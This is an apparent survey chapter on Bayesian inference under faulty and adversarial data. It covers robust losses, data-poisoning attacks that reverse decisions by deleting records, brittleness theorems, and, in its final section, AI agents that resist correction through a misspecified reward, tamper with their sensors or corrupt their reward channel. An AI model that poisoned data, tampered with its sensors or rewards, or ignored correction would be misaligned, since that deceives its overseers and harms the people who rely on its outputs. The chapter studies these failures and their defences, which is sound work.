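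The shortcut takes little computation but is sensitive to the outliers that the loss is meant to discount. The good readings in the pipe example have a variance of 16, which gives a rate of 2 for γ = 0.5. Including the readings stuck at 65 metres raises the variance to 269 and the rate to 4, so the learner gives every reading twice the weight it should. Fujisawa and colleagues note that a robust measure of spread could replace the ordinary variance.

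WoLF partly avoids the problem because its loss for a well-predicted reading is the ordinary Gaussian one, with the usual scale, but the engineer still has to choose c.

### What the probabilities mean

It is unclear whether a learner should accept a bet at 4 to 1 when a generalised posterior gives segment 3 a probability of 80%. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) show that the posterior weights are ordinary conditional probabilities only if the loss equals a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends on the data alone. They call the result a belief posterior if it meets this condition and a decision posterior otherwise. A decision posterior is a rule for spreading one's choices over the hypotheses after seeing the data.

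The absolute distance passes this test because it is the negative log-likelihood for Laplace errors. WoLF and the density-power loss fail because their losses level off for distant readings, which a negative log-likelihood over an unlimited range cannot do, as noted earlier. A loss can also fail because of a missing term, which is easy to overlook. If a learner estimates the size σ of a sensor's errors with the loss y²/(2σ²), which omits the log σ term of the Gaussian formula, a larger σ lowers the loss whatever the readings are.

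Ordinary Bayesian statistics compares models by their average likelihoods, which show how strongly the data favour one model over another. With a general loss, adding a term that depends only on the data can change the corresponding average by any factor without changing the posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing such models by how well they predict new data.

Bissiri and colleagues argue that beliefs can be updated without a likelihood. The value that minimises the expected loss is fixed but unknown, a person can have beliefs about it before seeing data, and the data are informative about it, so there must be some way to update those beliefs. They add that ordinary posterior probabilities also lose their clear meaning when nobody believes that any of the hypotheses is true. This is a fair reply to anyone who would use a Gaussian likelihood for a sensor known to fail, but it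 does not show that a loss-based probability of 80% can be used as a betting rate. An engineer who needs reliable probabilities should test them on cases with known answers, to see whether claims made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

### What is lost on clean data

Like heavy-tailed error models, these losses reduce precision somewhat when every reading is good. In the WoLF example with c = 2 and no faults, the average weight is 0.76, so the filter discards about a quarter of the information in a typical reading. Raising c to 4 increases the average weight to 0.91 but also doubles the maximum distance a single outlier can move the mean, from 0.71 to 1.41.

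In *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for programs that reconstruct an image from indirect measurements. They gave each component of a measurement its own weight, the square root of WoLF's. On an inverse scattering task, which recovers an object from the way it scatters waves, the weights lowered one program's quality score from 26.26 to 26.01 decibels on clean data but raised it from 19.37 to 25.24 with outliers. Another program's score fell further on clean data, from 25.77 to 23.94, and rose from 15.33 to 23.45 with outliers. Yang and colleagues set the threshold from the current differences between predicted and actual measurements. The results were stable when the threshold was at or above the 25th percentile of these differences, but a threshold at the 10th percentile suppressed useful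 measurements.

Hölder–Bayes has a different drawback, which is that it overestimates contamination when the data are clean. Its average estimate on clean data was 6.1% in one simulation and 3.5% in the other. The contaminated share cannot be negative, so any uncertainty about it pushes the average above zero. An inspector who removed the flagged readings would have discarded several dozen good ones out of 1,000.

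Robust losses can bias estimates when the errors are lopsided, as Marusic and colleagues show for waiting times. This bias, unlike the loss of precision, does not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose events occur at random at an average rate of one per hour, and the learner estimates the rate with a Huber score that treats any wait of more than twice the expected length as exactly twice that length. Long waits are normal in such data, but the learner shortens them all, so even with unlimited clean data it settles on a rate of 1.26 per hour. Subtracting the average score that the clean model would produce at the true rate, here −0.135, restores the right answer on clean data, provided that the clean model is correct.

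## Reports chosen or altered by an adversary

An adversary chooses errors for their effect on the learner, whereas a faulty sensor's errors occur regardless of that effect. The adversary can also make several sources agree and keep every false report within the normal range, so methods that look for extreme values may miss the false reports.

Suppose a learner with a flat prior averages 100 good readings with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds ten false readings, each 2 units above the true value. About one good reading in twenty is at least that far from the truth, so no false reading looks unusual on its own. Together they raise the average by 0.18, or 1.9 posterior standard deviations. Ten faulty readings with errors of 2 units in random directions would mostly cancel and typically move the average by only 0.06. Bounding the influence of each reading gives limited protection,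 since a WoLF filter with a threshold of 2 would still give a reading 2 units away half the weight of one that fits perfectly.

### What attackers know and what they can do

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the data and the form of the learner's model, a gray-box attacker knows part of this, and a black-box attacker knows none. The paper calls a learner oblivious if neither its prior nor its likelihood accounts for an attacker.

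Attackers also differ in what they can do to the data:

| Action | Effect | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Forging | Adds reports that no genuine source made | A missing or invalid signature |
| Perturbing | Changes the value of a genuine report | A mismatch with an independent copy |
| Deleting | Removes genuine reports | A gap in the numbering, or a total that is too low |
| Copying | Counts a genuine report more than once | Repeated serial numbers |

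Deletion is the hardest form of tampering to notice from the data alone, because every remaining record is genuine. A loss function that gives less weight to badly fitting records can't recover missing ones. The guarantees for a learner that faces a limited number of lies hold against an adversary, but they cover only false answers, not true answers that never arrive.

### Steering a posterior with genuine records

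Carreau and colleagues studied an attacker who can only delete or copy genuine records. The attacker chooses a target posterior and a maximum number of changes, and a program searches for the changes that bring the learner's posterior closest to the target. The program needs only random draws from the posterior, so the attack applies to almost any Bayesian model used in practice.

In one test, the learner used 404 records to estimate how house prices in Boston depend on 13 characteristics. The attacker wanted the number of rooms to appear irrelevant. Changing about 7% of the records reduced the estimated effect of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8 and left the estimated effect of a house's age almost unchanged. The attacker's program mostly deleted records of expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. It selected similar records when the learner used a different prior, which suggests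 that with enough data an attacker may not need to know the prior.

A second test used a trial in Mexico that randomly gave some of 16,560 businesses access to small loans. With the original data, the estimated effect on profit was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval (a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) just included zero. After 20 changes, or 0.12% of the records, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who saw only the second result would probably expand the loans. The attack also noticeably changed the estimated spread of profits, which could have alerted someone who knew what spread to expect.

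Even with a large data set, an adversary can change the result if it depends heavily on a few records. Carreau and colleagues found that noisy data are easier to manipulate because outlying points strongly influence the fit.

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) removed the need for an attacker to specify a whole target posterior. The attacker specifies only the quantities they care about, such as the average of one coefficient, and lets the rest of the posterior change freely.

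One test used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the full data, frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels, with a coefficient of 0.42 and an interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A developer who wanted to build on the flood plain might want to hide that association. Deleting 20 samples lowered the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

The deleted samples lay all along the river, included both frequently and rarely flooded sites, and were not the obvious outliers. Naveiro and colleagues also scored each sample by how strongly it supported a flooding effect, and only eight of the 20 deleted samples were among the 20 highest scorers. Deleting the 20 highest scorers instead left a coefficient of 0.27, with an interval still above zero. The attack worked better because it accounted for how the samples interact in the model, which is also why a reviewer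 who checks one variable at a time would probably miss it.

An attacker can also target the learner's confidence. In a simulation with 200 observations, a total of 100 deletions and copies raised the posterior variance of a coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28 but moved its posterior mean by no more than about 0.15. An attacker who wants to delay a decision may only need to create this uncertainty, although 100 changes to a data set of 200 records would be hard to hide.

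### Seven missing homes and a reversed decision

Naveiro and colleagues then attacked a decision directly, using measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from 919 homes in Minnesota. A regulator has to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to reduce radon. The work costs 2,000 and the expected health cost without it is 2,188, so the regulator should order the work. The attacker wants to prevent that order and may delete only measurements from homes in other counties.

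Seven deletions, 0.76% of the data, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. Most of the change came from a lower predicted radon level for Lake County. The deletions affected this prediction because the model estimates each county's level partly from that county's own homes and partly from a pattern across all counties that relates radon to uranium in the soil. The deletions also reduced the estimated variation between homes, which lowered the expected cost because very high radon levels are rare but costly. Two of the seven homes, in Carver County, had low radon levels, so someone looking only for missing high readings would not have suspected their removal.

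This result was obtained under conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew all the data, the prior, the likelihood and the regulator's costs. Naveiro and colleagues also chose Lake County because the original decision was close, with the expected health cost only 9% above the price of the work. Even there, their program could not reverse the decision with six deletions, and a county with a wider margin would have required more deletions.

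### The same calculation as an audit

An honest analyst can use the same search to find the smallest number of records whose deletion would change a conclusion. In the pipe example with a 10% error rate, the learner gave segment 3 a probability of 0.729 after five answers. Deleting one of the two truthful answers to the 1–4 question leaves segments 3 and 7 tied at 0.405, and deleting both puts segment 7 at 0.729. The conclusion depends on those two answers, so an engineer can ask the 1–4 question a few more times.

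With five answers, the engineer can try every deletion, but there are about 10^17 ways to choose seven homes from 919, so larger audits need approximations. Broderick and colleagues have proposed one that ranks all records once, by how much removing each would change the result. Naveiro and colleagues show that the simplest of their own attacks is nearly the same calculation. The ranking goes out of date as records are removed. In the soil data, deleting 40 records using a single ranking did not bring the coefficient to zero, but methods that recalculated along the way came close with 20 deletions.

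A conclusion is fragile if an audit finds a small set of records that reverses it, but if the audit finds none, a better search still might. An audit can't list records that somebody has deleted, but it can show that a decision is close. After the radon attack, the expected health cost was only about 1% below the price of the work. An attacker who makes as few changes as possible will often leave a margin this narrow, so a close decision is a reason to check where the data came from before acting on them.

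### Five sensors that disagree

Coordination among sensors matters even when the learner sees every report. Suppose five sensors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and the learner starts with even odds. Sensors A, B and C report "no", and D and E report "yes". If their errors are independent, these reports have a probability of 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00081 if the answer is yes and 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.00729 if it is no. The learner's updated probability of "yes" is therefore 0.10.

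Now suppose the learner gives a 5% probability to an attacker having taken over A, B and C together, in which case they always say "no". D and E remain honest, so:

P(reports | yes) = 0.95 × 0.00081 + 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.0413

P(reports | no) = 0.95 × 0.00729 + 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0074

The probability of "yes" rises to 0.85. The small suspicion has a large effect because good sensors rarely split three to two. An attack makes this pattern about 100 times as probable as independent errors do, so the learner becomes 84% sure that an attack occurred. A prior suspicion of 0.8% would have made "yes" and "no" equally probable.

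A second attacker could exploit this. If the true answer is no, and A, B and C honestly say so, an attacker who controls only D and E can make both say "yes" and bring the learner to 0.85 for the wrong answer. The learner should therefore consider that possibility too. With a 5% probability for each takeover, and no chance of both at once, the probability of "yes" is 0.49:

| What the learner allows for | Probability of "yes" |
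|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 0.10 |
| A 5% chance that A, B and C always say "no" | 0.85 |
| The same, and a 5% chance that D and E always say "yes" | 0.49 |

The reports are the same in all three rows, so the result depends almost entirely on which conspiracies the learner considered in advance. The learner needs a reason to assign 5% to a conspiracy of A, B and C in particular, such as a shared password or supplier. If it suspects only that some three sensors may be under joint control, it should divide the 5% among the ten possible trios and the two answers each could give. Only one of those 20 possibilities fits the reports, which makes the probability of "yes" 0.29.

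### Modelling the opponent

An opponent model is a fault model that includes the attacker's aims. Suppose a laboratory reports whether a site is safe. There is a 20% chance that a developer controls the laboratory and makes it always report "safe". Otherwise, the laboratory is right 90% of the time. Only an honest laboratory would report "unsafe", so that report still has a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 in favor of the site being unsafe. A report of "safe" has a probability of 0.92 if the site is safe and 0.28 if it isn't, so it favors the site being safe by only about 3.3 to 1.

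An attacker, unlike a broken sensor, can respond to this defence. If the learner discounts "safe" reports, the developer may block "unsafe" reports instead, so the model must also include the probability of receiving no report in each state. The five-sensor example also shows that an incomplete list of opponents can be worse than no list.

Naveiro and colleagues note that existing Bayesian defences of this kind address evasion, in which the attacker alters a case that a trained model has to judge. They say the natural next step is to extend these defences to poisoning, using attacks like their own to model the opponent.

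### Taking the median of several posteriors

Another defence needs no description of the attacker. In *Robust and scalable Bayes via a median of subset posterior measures* (2014), Minsker, Srivastava and colleagues divide the data into separate groups, calculate a posterior for each, and combine the posteriors by a median. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. If five groups place the leak at 24.1, 25.3, 25.8, 70 and 70 metres, the median is 25.8 and the average is 43. For whole posteriors, they use the distribution with the smallest total distance to the group posteriors.

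They guarantee that if every untouched group has at least a 6/7 chance of being within some distance of the truth, the median is within 1.52 times that distance, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the number of groups grows. This result applies when fewer than a third of the groups are corrupted, and they note that a more general version covers any share below one half. The corrupted records can have any values.

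The protected share of individual records is much smaller. With 1,000 readings in 20 groups, one bad reading may spoil a group, so an attacker may need only ten readings, or 1% of the data, to spoil half the groups. Minsker and colleagues note that the tolerated share of bad records approaches zero as the groups grow, although the tolerated number can still increase. Smaller groups allow for more corruption, but each one contains less information. To keep seven deletions from affecting half the groups in the radon survey, an analyst would need at least 15 groups of about 61 homes each. The survey covers 85 Minnesota counties, so most groups would contain few or no homes from Lake County.

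The method works best when each source has its own group. An attacker who controls one sensor, for example, can then spoil only one posterior, however many reports that sensor sends. Minsker and Yao (2022) later developed a related posterior in *Median of Means Principle for Bayesian Inference* and proved that, under suitable conditions, its credible intervals correspond to conventional confidence intervals.

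### Source limits, authentication and the majority limit

A simpler way to restrict a source is to cap its total effect on the odds. Suppose four honest sensors each answer "yes" once, and a fifth, controlled by an attacker, answers "no" ten times. If the learner treats all the answers as independent and 90% reliable, the odds favor "no" by 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1. If it lets each sensor change the odds by at most a factor of 9, they favor "yes" by 729 to 1. The cap also discards evidence from an honest sensor that has made ten independent measurements.

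Caps on each source's influence fail if the attacker can register new sources, because ten invented sensors together get ten times the influence allowed to one. The learner therefore needs authentication. A digital signature shows that a report came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody altered it on the way. If sources also number their reports, the learner can detect copies and gaps. Carreau and colleagues warn that deleting duplicates without such numbers is a weak defence, because data often contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can attack using only deletions.

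An authenticated report can still be false. An attacker who controls a sensor can sign false readings with the sensor's own key, and one who removes readings before the sensor numbers them leaves no gap in the sequence. Gaps can also have innocent causes. The radon data, for example, exclude incomplete records, so an attacker who removed a few homes could plausibly attribute their absence to that rule.

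All these defences can fail when the attacker controls enough sources. Suppose four sensors never err unless an attacker controls them, and the attacker may control any two. Two report a leak in segment 3 and the other two report segment 7. Either pair could be compromised, and more reports from the same four sensors need not help, because the attacker can make the compromised pair behave exactly as a working pair would if the leak were in the other segment. An attacker who controls three of the four can make the one correct sensor look faulty. The majority is right if the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors, but if the attacker controls half or more, no rule that treats all the sensors alike can guarantee the right answer.

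A learner can overcome this majority limit only with information that distinguishes between the sources, such as a sensor the attacker cannot tamper with or a question with a known answer.

### The brittleness theorems

The attacks so far change only the data. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) instead held the data fixed and concluded that, for continuous readings, a tiny change in the model can move the posterior almost anywhere.

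Suppose, for example, that the pipe's distance sensor reads 25.3 metres, which points to segment 3. Someone then changes the sensor model for segments 1 to 7 so that readings within half a millimetre of 25.3 have probability zero. This removes at most 0.01% of the probability under any segment, so the old and new models are almost identical by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But the actual reading falls within the excluded range, so the learner rules out segments 1 to 7 and becomes certain of segment 8.

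Their first theorem generalises this example. It applies when very narrow ranges of readings have very small probabilities under every hypothesis, as in most models with continuous readings. However small the permitted change to the model, if the readings are recorded finely enough, such a change can move the posterior value of any chosen quantity at least as high or as low as the original prior allowed. This is true for any number of readings and whatever their values. Following Cromwell's rule widens the range, because a prior that excludes nothing allows every value.

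The second theorem concerns an engineer who specifies only some features of the prior and leaves infinitely many others open. For an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, the specified features might be beliefs about its first k moments, which are the averages of X, X² and so on up to X^k. Under weak conditions, priors that agree on all the specified features can still give posterior values across the whole possible range.

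For a single reading known to within δ, and beliefs about the moments spread uniformly over their possible values, a later result gives a number. The prior estimate of the distribution's average is 1/2, but the highest posterior estimate is at least:

1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

With one moment and a resolution of a millionth, this is 0.90. With five moments, the formula guarantees 0.90 only at a resolution of about 10^(−23), far finer than ordinary instruments can achieve.

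### Replies to the theorems

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but reject the models behind it. In their example, four readings between 0.15 and 0.40 give a posterior mean of 0.26 for a parameter whose true value is 0.30. Cutting notches in the model's probability density at those four readings, for every parameter value below 0.99, pushes the posterior mean above 0.99, although the chance of four such low readings at 0.99 is about 10^(−38). They argue that nobody could place the notches before seeing the data or would believe in them afterwards.

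Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out testing conclusions against a range of priors. That is a fair defence of the theorems as worst-case results, but it doesn't make the notches more likely to occur by accident. Wallstrom and Higdon's reply is less reassuring when there is an attacker, because an attacker who can edit the sensor model after seeing the data can place a notch deliberately, and one who knows of an existing gap in the model can send a reading into it.

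The statistician Michael Evans objects that real measurements have limited range and precision, so the set of possible data is always finite. In *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, he adds that a wide range of posterior values means little if the class of priors is too large, and that analysts should check both the model and the prior against the data. Owhadi and colleagues agree that inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. If the pipe's sensor rounds to whole metres, a reading of 25 has a probability of about 10% under segment 3, and a tiny change to the model cannot remove that probability. The theorems of Owhadi and colleagues allow for limited resolution only if it is fine compared with the change in the model.

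The result also depends on how one measures a small change. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, measures changes in the logarithm of the likelihood at the observed data, averaged over the prior. By this measure, a notch that sets the likelihood to zero is an infinite change. For small changes, the total variation distance between the two posteriors is at most roughly the change divided by Z, where Z is the average likelihood, scaled so that its maximum is 1. If one of eight equally likely segments fits the data and the others do not, Z is about 1/8, so an average change of 0.01 moves the posterior by at most about 0.08. If only one hypothesis in a thousand fits, the bound for the same change is above 1 and therefore uninformative, since total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Sprungk therefore confirms part of the original warning, because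 a posterior becomes more sensitive to the model as it becomes more concentrated.

*Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) notes that resisting a small share of arbitrary data requires stability in total variation, but the standard theory of when a posterior converges to the truth relies on KL divergence, a much stricter measure. Changing the update rule can help, and *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) proves that predictions based on a density-power loss are stable across a range of similar models.

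Owhadi and colleagues also tried ruling out notches by requiring every model to give each reading a probability within a factor γ of a reference value. If γ is 1, every model gives the data the same probability, so the learner is perfectly robust but learns nothing. For any larger γ, two models can differ by a factor of γ² on each reading, and these differences multiply across readings. In their example, a prior estimate of at most 1/2 can rise as high as 1 ÷ (1 + γ^(−2n)) after n readings. With a tolerance of 10% (γ = 1.1), that upper limit is 0.87 after ten readings and 0.99 after 25.

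An attacker who could alter a sensor's calibration file by 10% in either direction would have the same power, a factor of up to 1.21 per reading. In the pipe example, a good distance reading typically favours segment 3 over segment 4 by about 23 to 1, so the altered file would barely slow the learner down. But if the honest evidence favours the truth by less than 1.21 to 1 per reading, the attacker can outweigh it, and more readings make the learner more confident of the wrong answer.

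## AI agents that learn from human feedback and can affect their sensors

An AI agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, differs from the learners discussed so far in two ways. Its data include instructions and ratings from people, which it has to interpret as evidence of what they want. Its actions can also change what its sensors show, so the agent itself may cause the faults in its data. The earlier learners could at most choose their questions, and asking did not change the world.

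### A sign error that makes corrections uninformative

Designers often cannot write down exactly what an agent should aim for. One proposal is to give the agent a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes) with some unknown quantities, which the agent infers from what people tell it to do. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the formula itself contains an error.

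In Carey's example, the agent chooses between two actions. Action B is always worth 1. Action A is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so A is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends the better action, except in a small share of cases, say 0.5%, when the recommendation is random. The person therefore recommends B with a probability of 99.75% if θ is 1 and 0.25% if θ is 0, so a recommendation of B makes the agent 99.75% sure that θ is 1.

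Suppose a programmer typed a plus sign by mistake, so the agent believes that A is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The agent then believes that A is better whatever θ is, and that a person would recommend B only at random. A recommendation of B has a probability of 0.25% under both values of θ, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of each value stays at 50% however often the person repeats the correction. The agent treats each repetition as another slip and continues to prefer A. Carey concludes that the posterior will not converge on the true value. Earlier theorems had shown that such an agent does no harm on average when it departs from its instructions, but they assume that its posterior is correct.

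Ten such instructions in a row would have a probability of about 10^(−26) under the agent's model, which is strong evidence against the model. Bayesian updating doesn't take this into account because, as Noor and Yang explained, only the ratio of the likelihoods affects the result. A fault model fixes this case. If the agent assigns a 1% probability to the sign being wrong, the probability that the sign is wrong and θ = 1 rises to 67% after one instruction to choose B and to 99.9% after a second. But this works only for errors the designer thought to include. Carey points out that a wrong prior can cause the same problem, and that reasoning about every possible error is computationally intractable.

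### Which errors about people are harmless

An agent can also learn from people's behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their actions. This requires a model of how the person behaves, which plays the role of the sensor model. In a common model, Boltzmann rationality, the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value of the action). The person picks at random when β is zero and nearly always picks the best action when β is high.

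Getting β wrong is harmless, because a person with β = 2 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of plans. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a general framework for finding errors like this, which leave the inferred reward function equivalent to the true one.

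Other errors can do great damage even when tiny. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all plans identically. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, the reward function it learns cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the person's actual one, which they regard as a very large error.

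For example, suppose the learner believes that a person values a reward one step later at 91% of its present value, when the true figure is 90%. A reward function could give 910 for entering the kitchen and subtract 1,000 one step later. At 91% the two amounts cancel, so the learner predicts the same behaviour with or without them and may include them in the reward function it infers. At the true 90%, the later penalty is worth only 900, which leaves a gain of 10 for every visit to the kitchen. With larger amounts, this spurious gain could outweigh everything the person cares about.

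Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about where actions lead, and another for small errors in the observed behaviour. Under their general condition, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality reliably infers rewards close to the true ones only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for somebody with nearly the same preferences. Real people's errors are unlikely to meet this condition.

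These are worst-case results that allow almost any reward function, including the odd one about the kitchen. A designer could rule out such functions by giving them a prior probability of zero, but might then rule out the true one too. Learning the behavioural model from the same data is also difficult. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's rewards and their behavioural model from one data set.

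### Good outcomes and readings that only look good

An agent that plans ahead may predict what its sensors would show after each possible plan and choose the plan with the best predicted readings. A plan that would corrupt the sensors can have predicted readings as good as those of a plan that succeeds.

An agent that can affect its sensors poses a worse problem than an ordinary sensor fault because it chooses plans that lead to good readings. Suppose that one plan in a thousand achieves the goal and one in a million makes the sensors falsely show success. Of all the plans with good readings, 99.9% succeed. If the goal is so hard that only one plan in a billion achieves it, 99.9% of the plans with good readings involve corrupted sensors. A random plan is equally likely to corrupt the sensors in both cases, but a search for good readings mostly finds whichever cause of them is more common.

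The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks whether a program could tell the two kinds of plan apart by examining how the predictor reaches its prediction. Normally the predictor forecasts coherent readings because the sensors reflect a coherent world. After tampering, it forecasts them because somebody designed the false readings to look coherent. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores whether such differences are always detectable.

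The article's main analogy is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n, for a random number a smaller than n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Testing random numbers rarely turns one up, but a search for a number above 3 that always passes and is also divisible by 3 will find only Carmichael numbers, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3.

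Tests better than the Fermat test can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, which is some evidence that a distinguishing test usually exists. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for many years before they found a robust one, and a learning program might likewise find the predictor without finding the test. The article gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

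An alternative is to add sensors and protect them until tampering is harder than doing the task. ARC thinks this could plausibly work for some time, but objects that sensor readings are ultimately stored in a data centre, where a sufficiently capable system could alter them. Safety would then depend on the defenders staying stronger than the systems they monitor.

### Rewards that the agent can corrupt

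In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each step and tries to collect as much reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward from the observed one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

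They first show that without any assumptions about corruption, no agent can reliably learn to do well. Rewards run from 0 to 1. For any world, there is a reversed world where a place with a true reward of r has 1 − r instead, and where the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Its worst-case regret, meaning the most reward it can lose in any world compared with an agent that knows that world, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

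A Bayesian agent can do badly even under assumptions that make the task easier. Everitt and colleagues let the agent move anywhere and stay there, make high rewards common, and allow at most two corrupt places. The agent knows all this and uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. For almost any prior, it can still lose 1 − 1/n in reward per step, where n is the number of places that might be corrupt. With ten such places, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. Once the agent has visited every place, it settles on the one whose reading seems most promising. In some possible world with exactly the same readings, that place has the lowest true reward, and nothing the agent can observe would reveal this. This loss is again a worst case, and averaged over its own prior, the agent does as well as any agent could with the same evidence.

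The agent learns about each place only while it is there, so the only evidence about a corrupt place comes from that place itself. Suppose a robot knows that the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and that at most one of them corrupts the robot's readings. It reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Three explanations remain: both readings are right, the shower reading is corrupt and both places are worth 0, or the kitchen reading is corrupt and both are worth 1.

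Now suppose the robot receives a report on both the kitchen and the shower in each place, for example by asking a person. Both times, it hears that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. Those values could be wrong only if both places were corrupt, so the reports must be true. If the reports had disagreed about the shower, the robot would have needed a report from a third place.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q places are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided that it can observe each place's reward either from somewhere known to be safe or from more than 2q places. The uncorrupted viewpoints must be in the majority, as with sensors under an attacker's control, so five viewpoints are enough if two places are corrupt. Watching what people do may not provide enough viewpoints, since an action mostly reveals the value of places that the person could soon reach.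 Stories and careful human evaluations can describe any place, wherever the agent receives them.

The rule assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. If the person answering misjudges showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room, so more viewpoints won't help.

When outside feedback is unavailable, the agent can protect itself by optimising less. A quantilising agent picks at random among all places whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. If 0.1% of places are corrupt and high rewards are common, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This guarantee fails if good places are as rare as corrupt ones.

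### A safety bound from cautious hypotheses

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and adds a guardrail that rejects any action too likely to cause harm. The probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is true, and averaging over theories can hide a danger that only a minority of them predict. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the probability of harm with the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

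The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the highest one given by any theory it keeps. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

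The proof depends on how far the true theory's posterior probability can fall. If the true theory generates the data, the average of 1 ÷ (its posterior) never rises, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. If the true theory has a prior of 1/8, its posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 1/800.

This result holds despite false observations if the true theory describes how they arise, but fails if the theory is right about the world and wrong about the sensor. In the pipe example, suppose each theory places the leak in a different one of the eight segments and assumes independent sensor errors at a 10% rate. Set α to 0.001, which is low enough for δ = 1%. The leak is in segment 3, but the sensor is stuck on "no". After it answers "no" three times when asked whether the leak is in segments 1–4, the probability of segment 3 is 0.034%,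 and the guardrail drops that theory. If opening a valve would cause harm only with a leak in segment 3, the guardrail now approves opening it.

The remedy is again to include the sensor's condition in each theory. If the prior probability of a jam is 10%, the true theory, "segment 3 and jammed", starts at 1.25% and rises to 2.9% after three "no" answers. The guardrail keeps this theory and rejects the action. But α now has to be ten times smaller, and each added fault makes the agent less useful as well as safer. As long as a jam remains plausible, for example, the guardrail also rejects any action that would be harmful with a leak in any one of the eight segments.

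Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on an agent choosing among ten actions, some of which could end the episode by "exploding". With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rejected very few and the agent usually failed early. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories. No observations were corrupted and the true theory was among those considered, so the test doesn't show how the guardrail handles faulty data.

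Bengio and colleagues also describe a failure that no amount of data corrects. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when the system records harm make the same predictions while the recording works. If the recording fails, the data fit the second theory better, and the guardrail learns to prevent only recorded harm. The researchers suggest counting any interference with the recording as harm, so that the system tries to avoid the first instance of interference.

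### Keeping sets of environments

The bound holds only if the true theory has a positive prior, which is a strong assumption when the environment includes people, other programs and the agent's own hardware. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives a simple example in which this assumption fails. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, but the coin actually gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in the next run, and more data never correct this error.

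In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) proposed a framework for such cases. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. The agent judges each plan by its result under the distribution where it does worst, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. Such a hypothesis can specify how some parts of the world behave and leave others open. For example, it could specify that a sensor works indoors but allow any reading outdoors.

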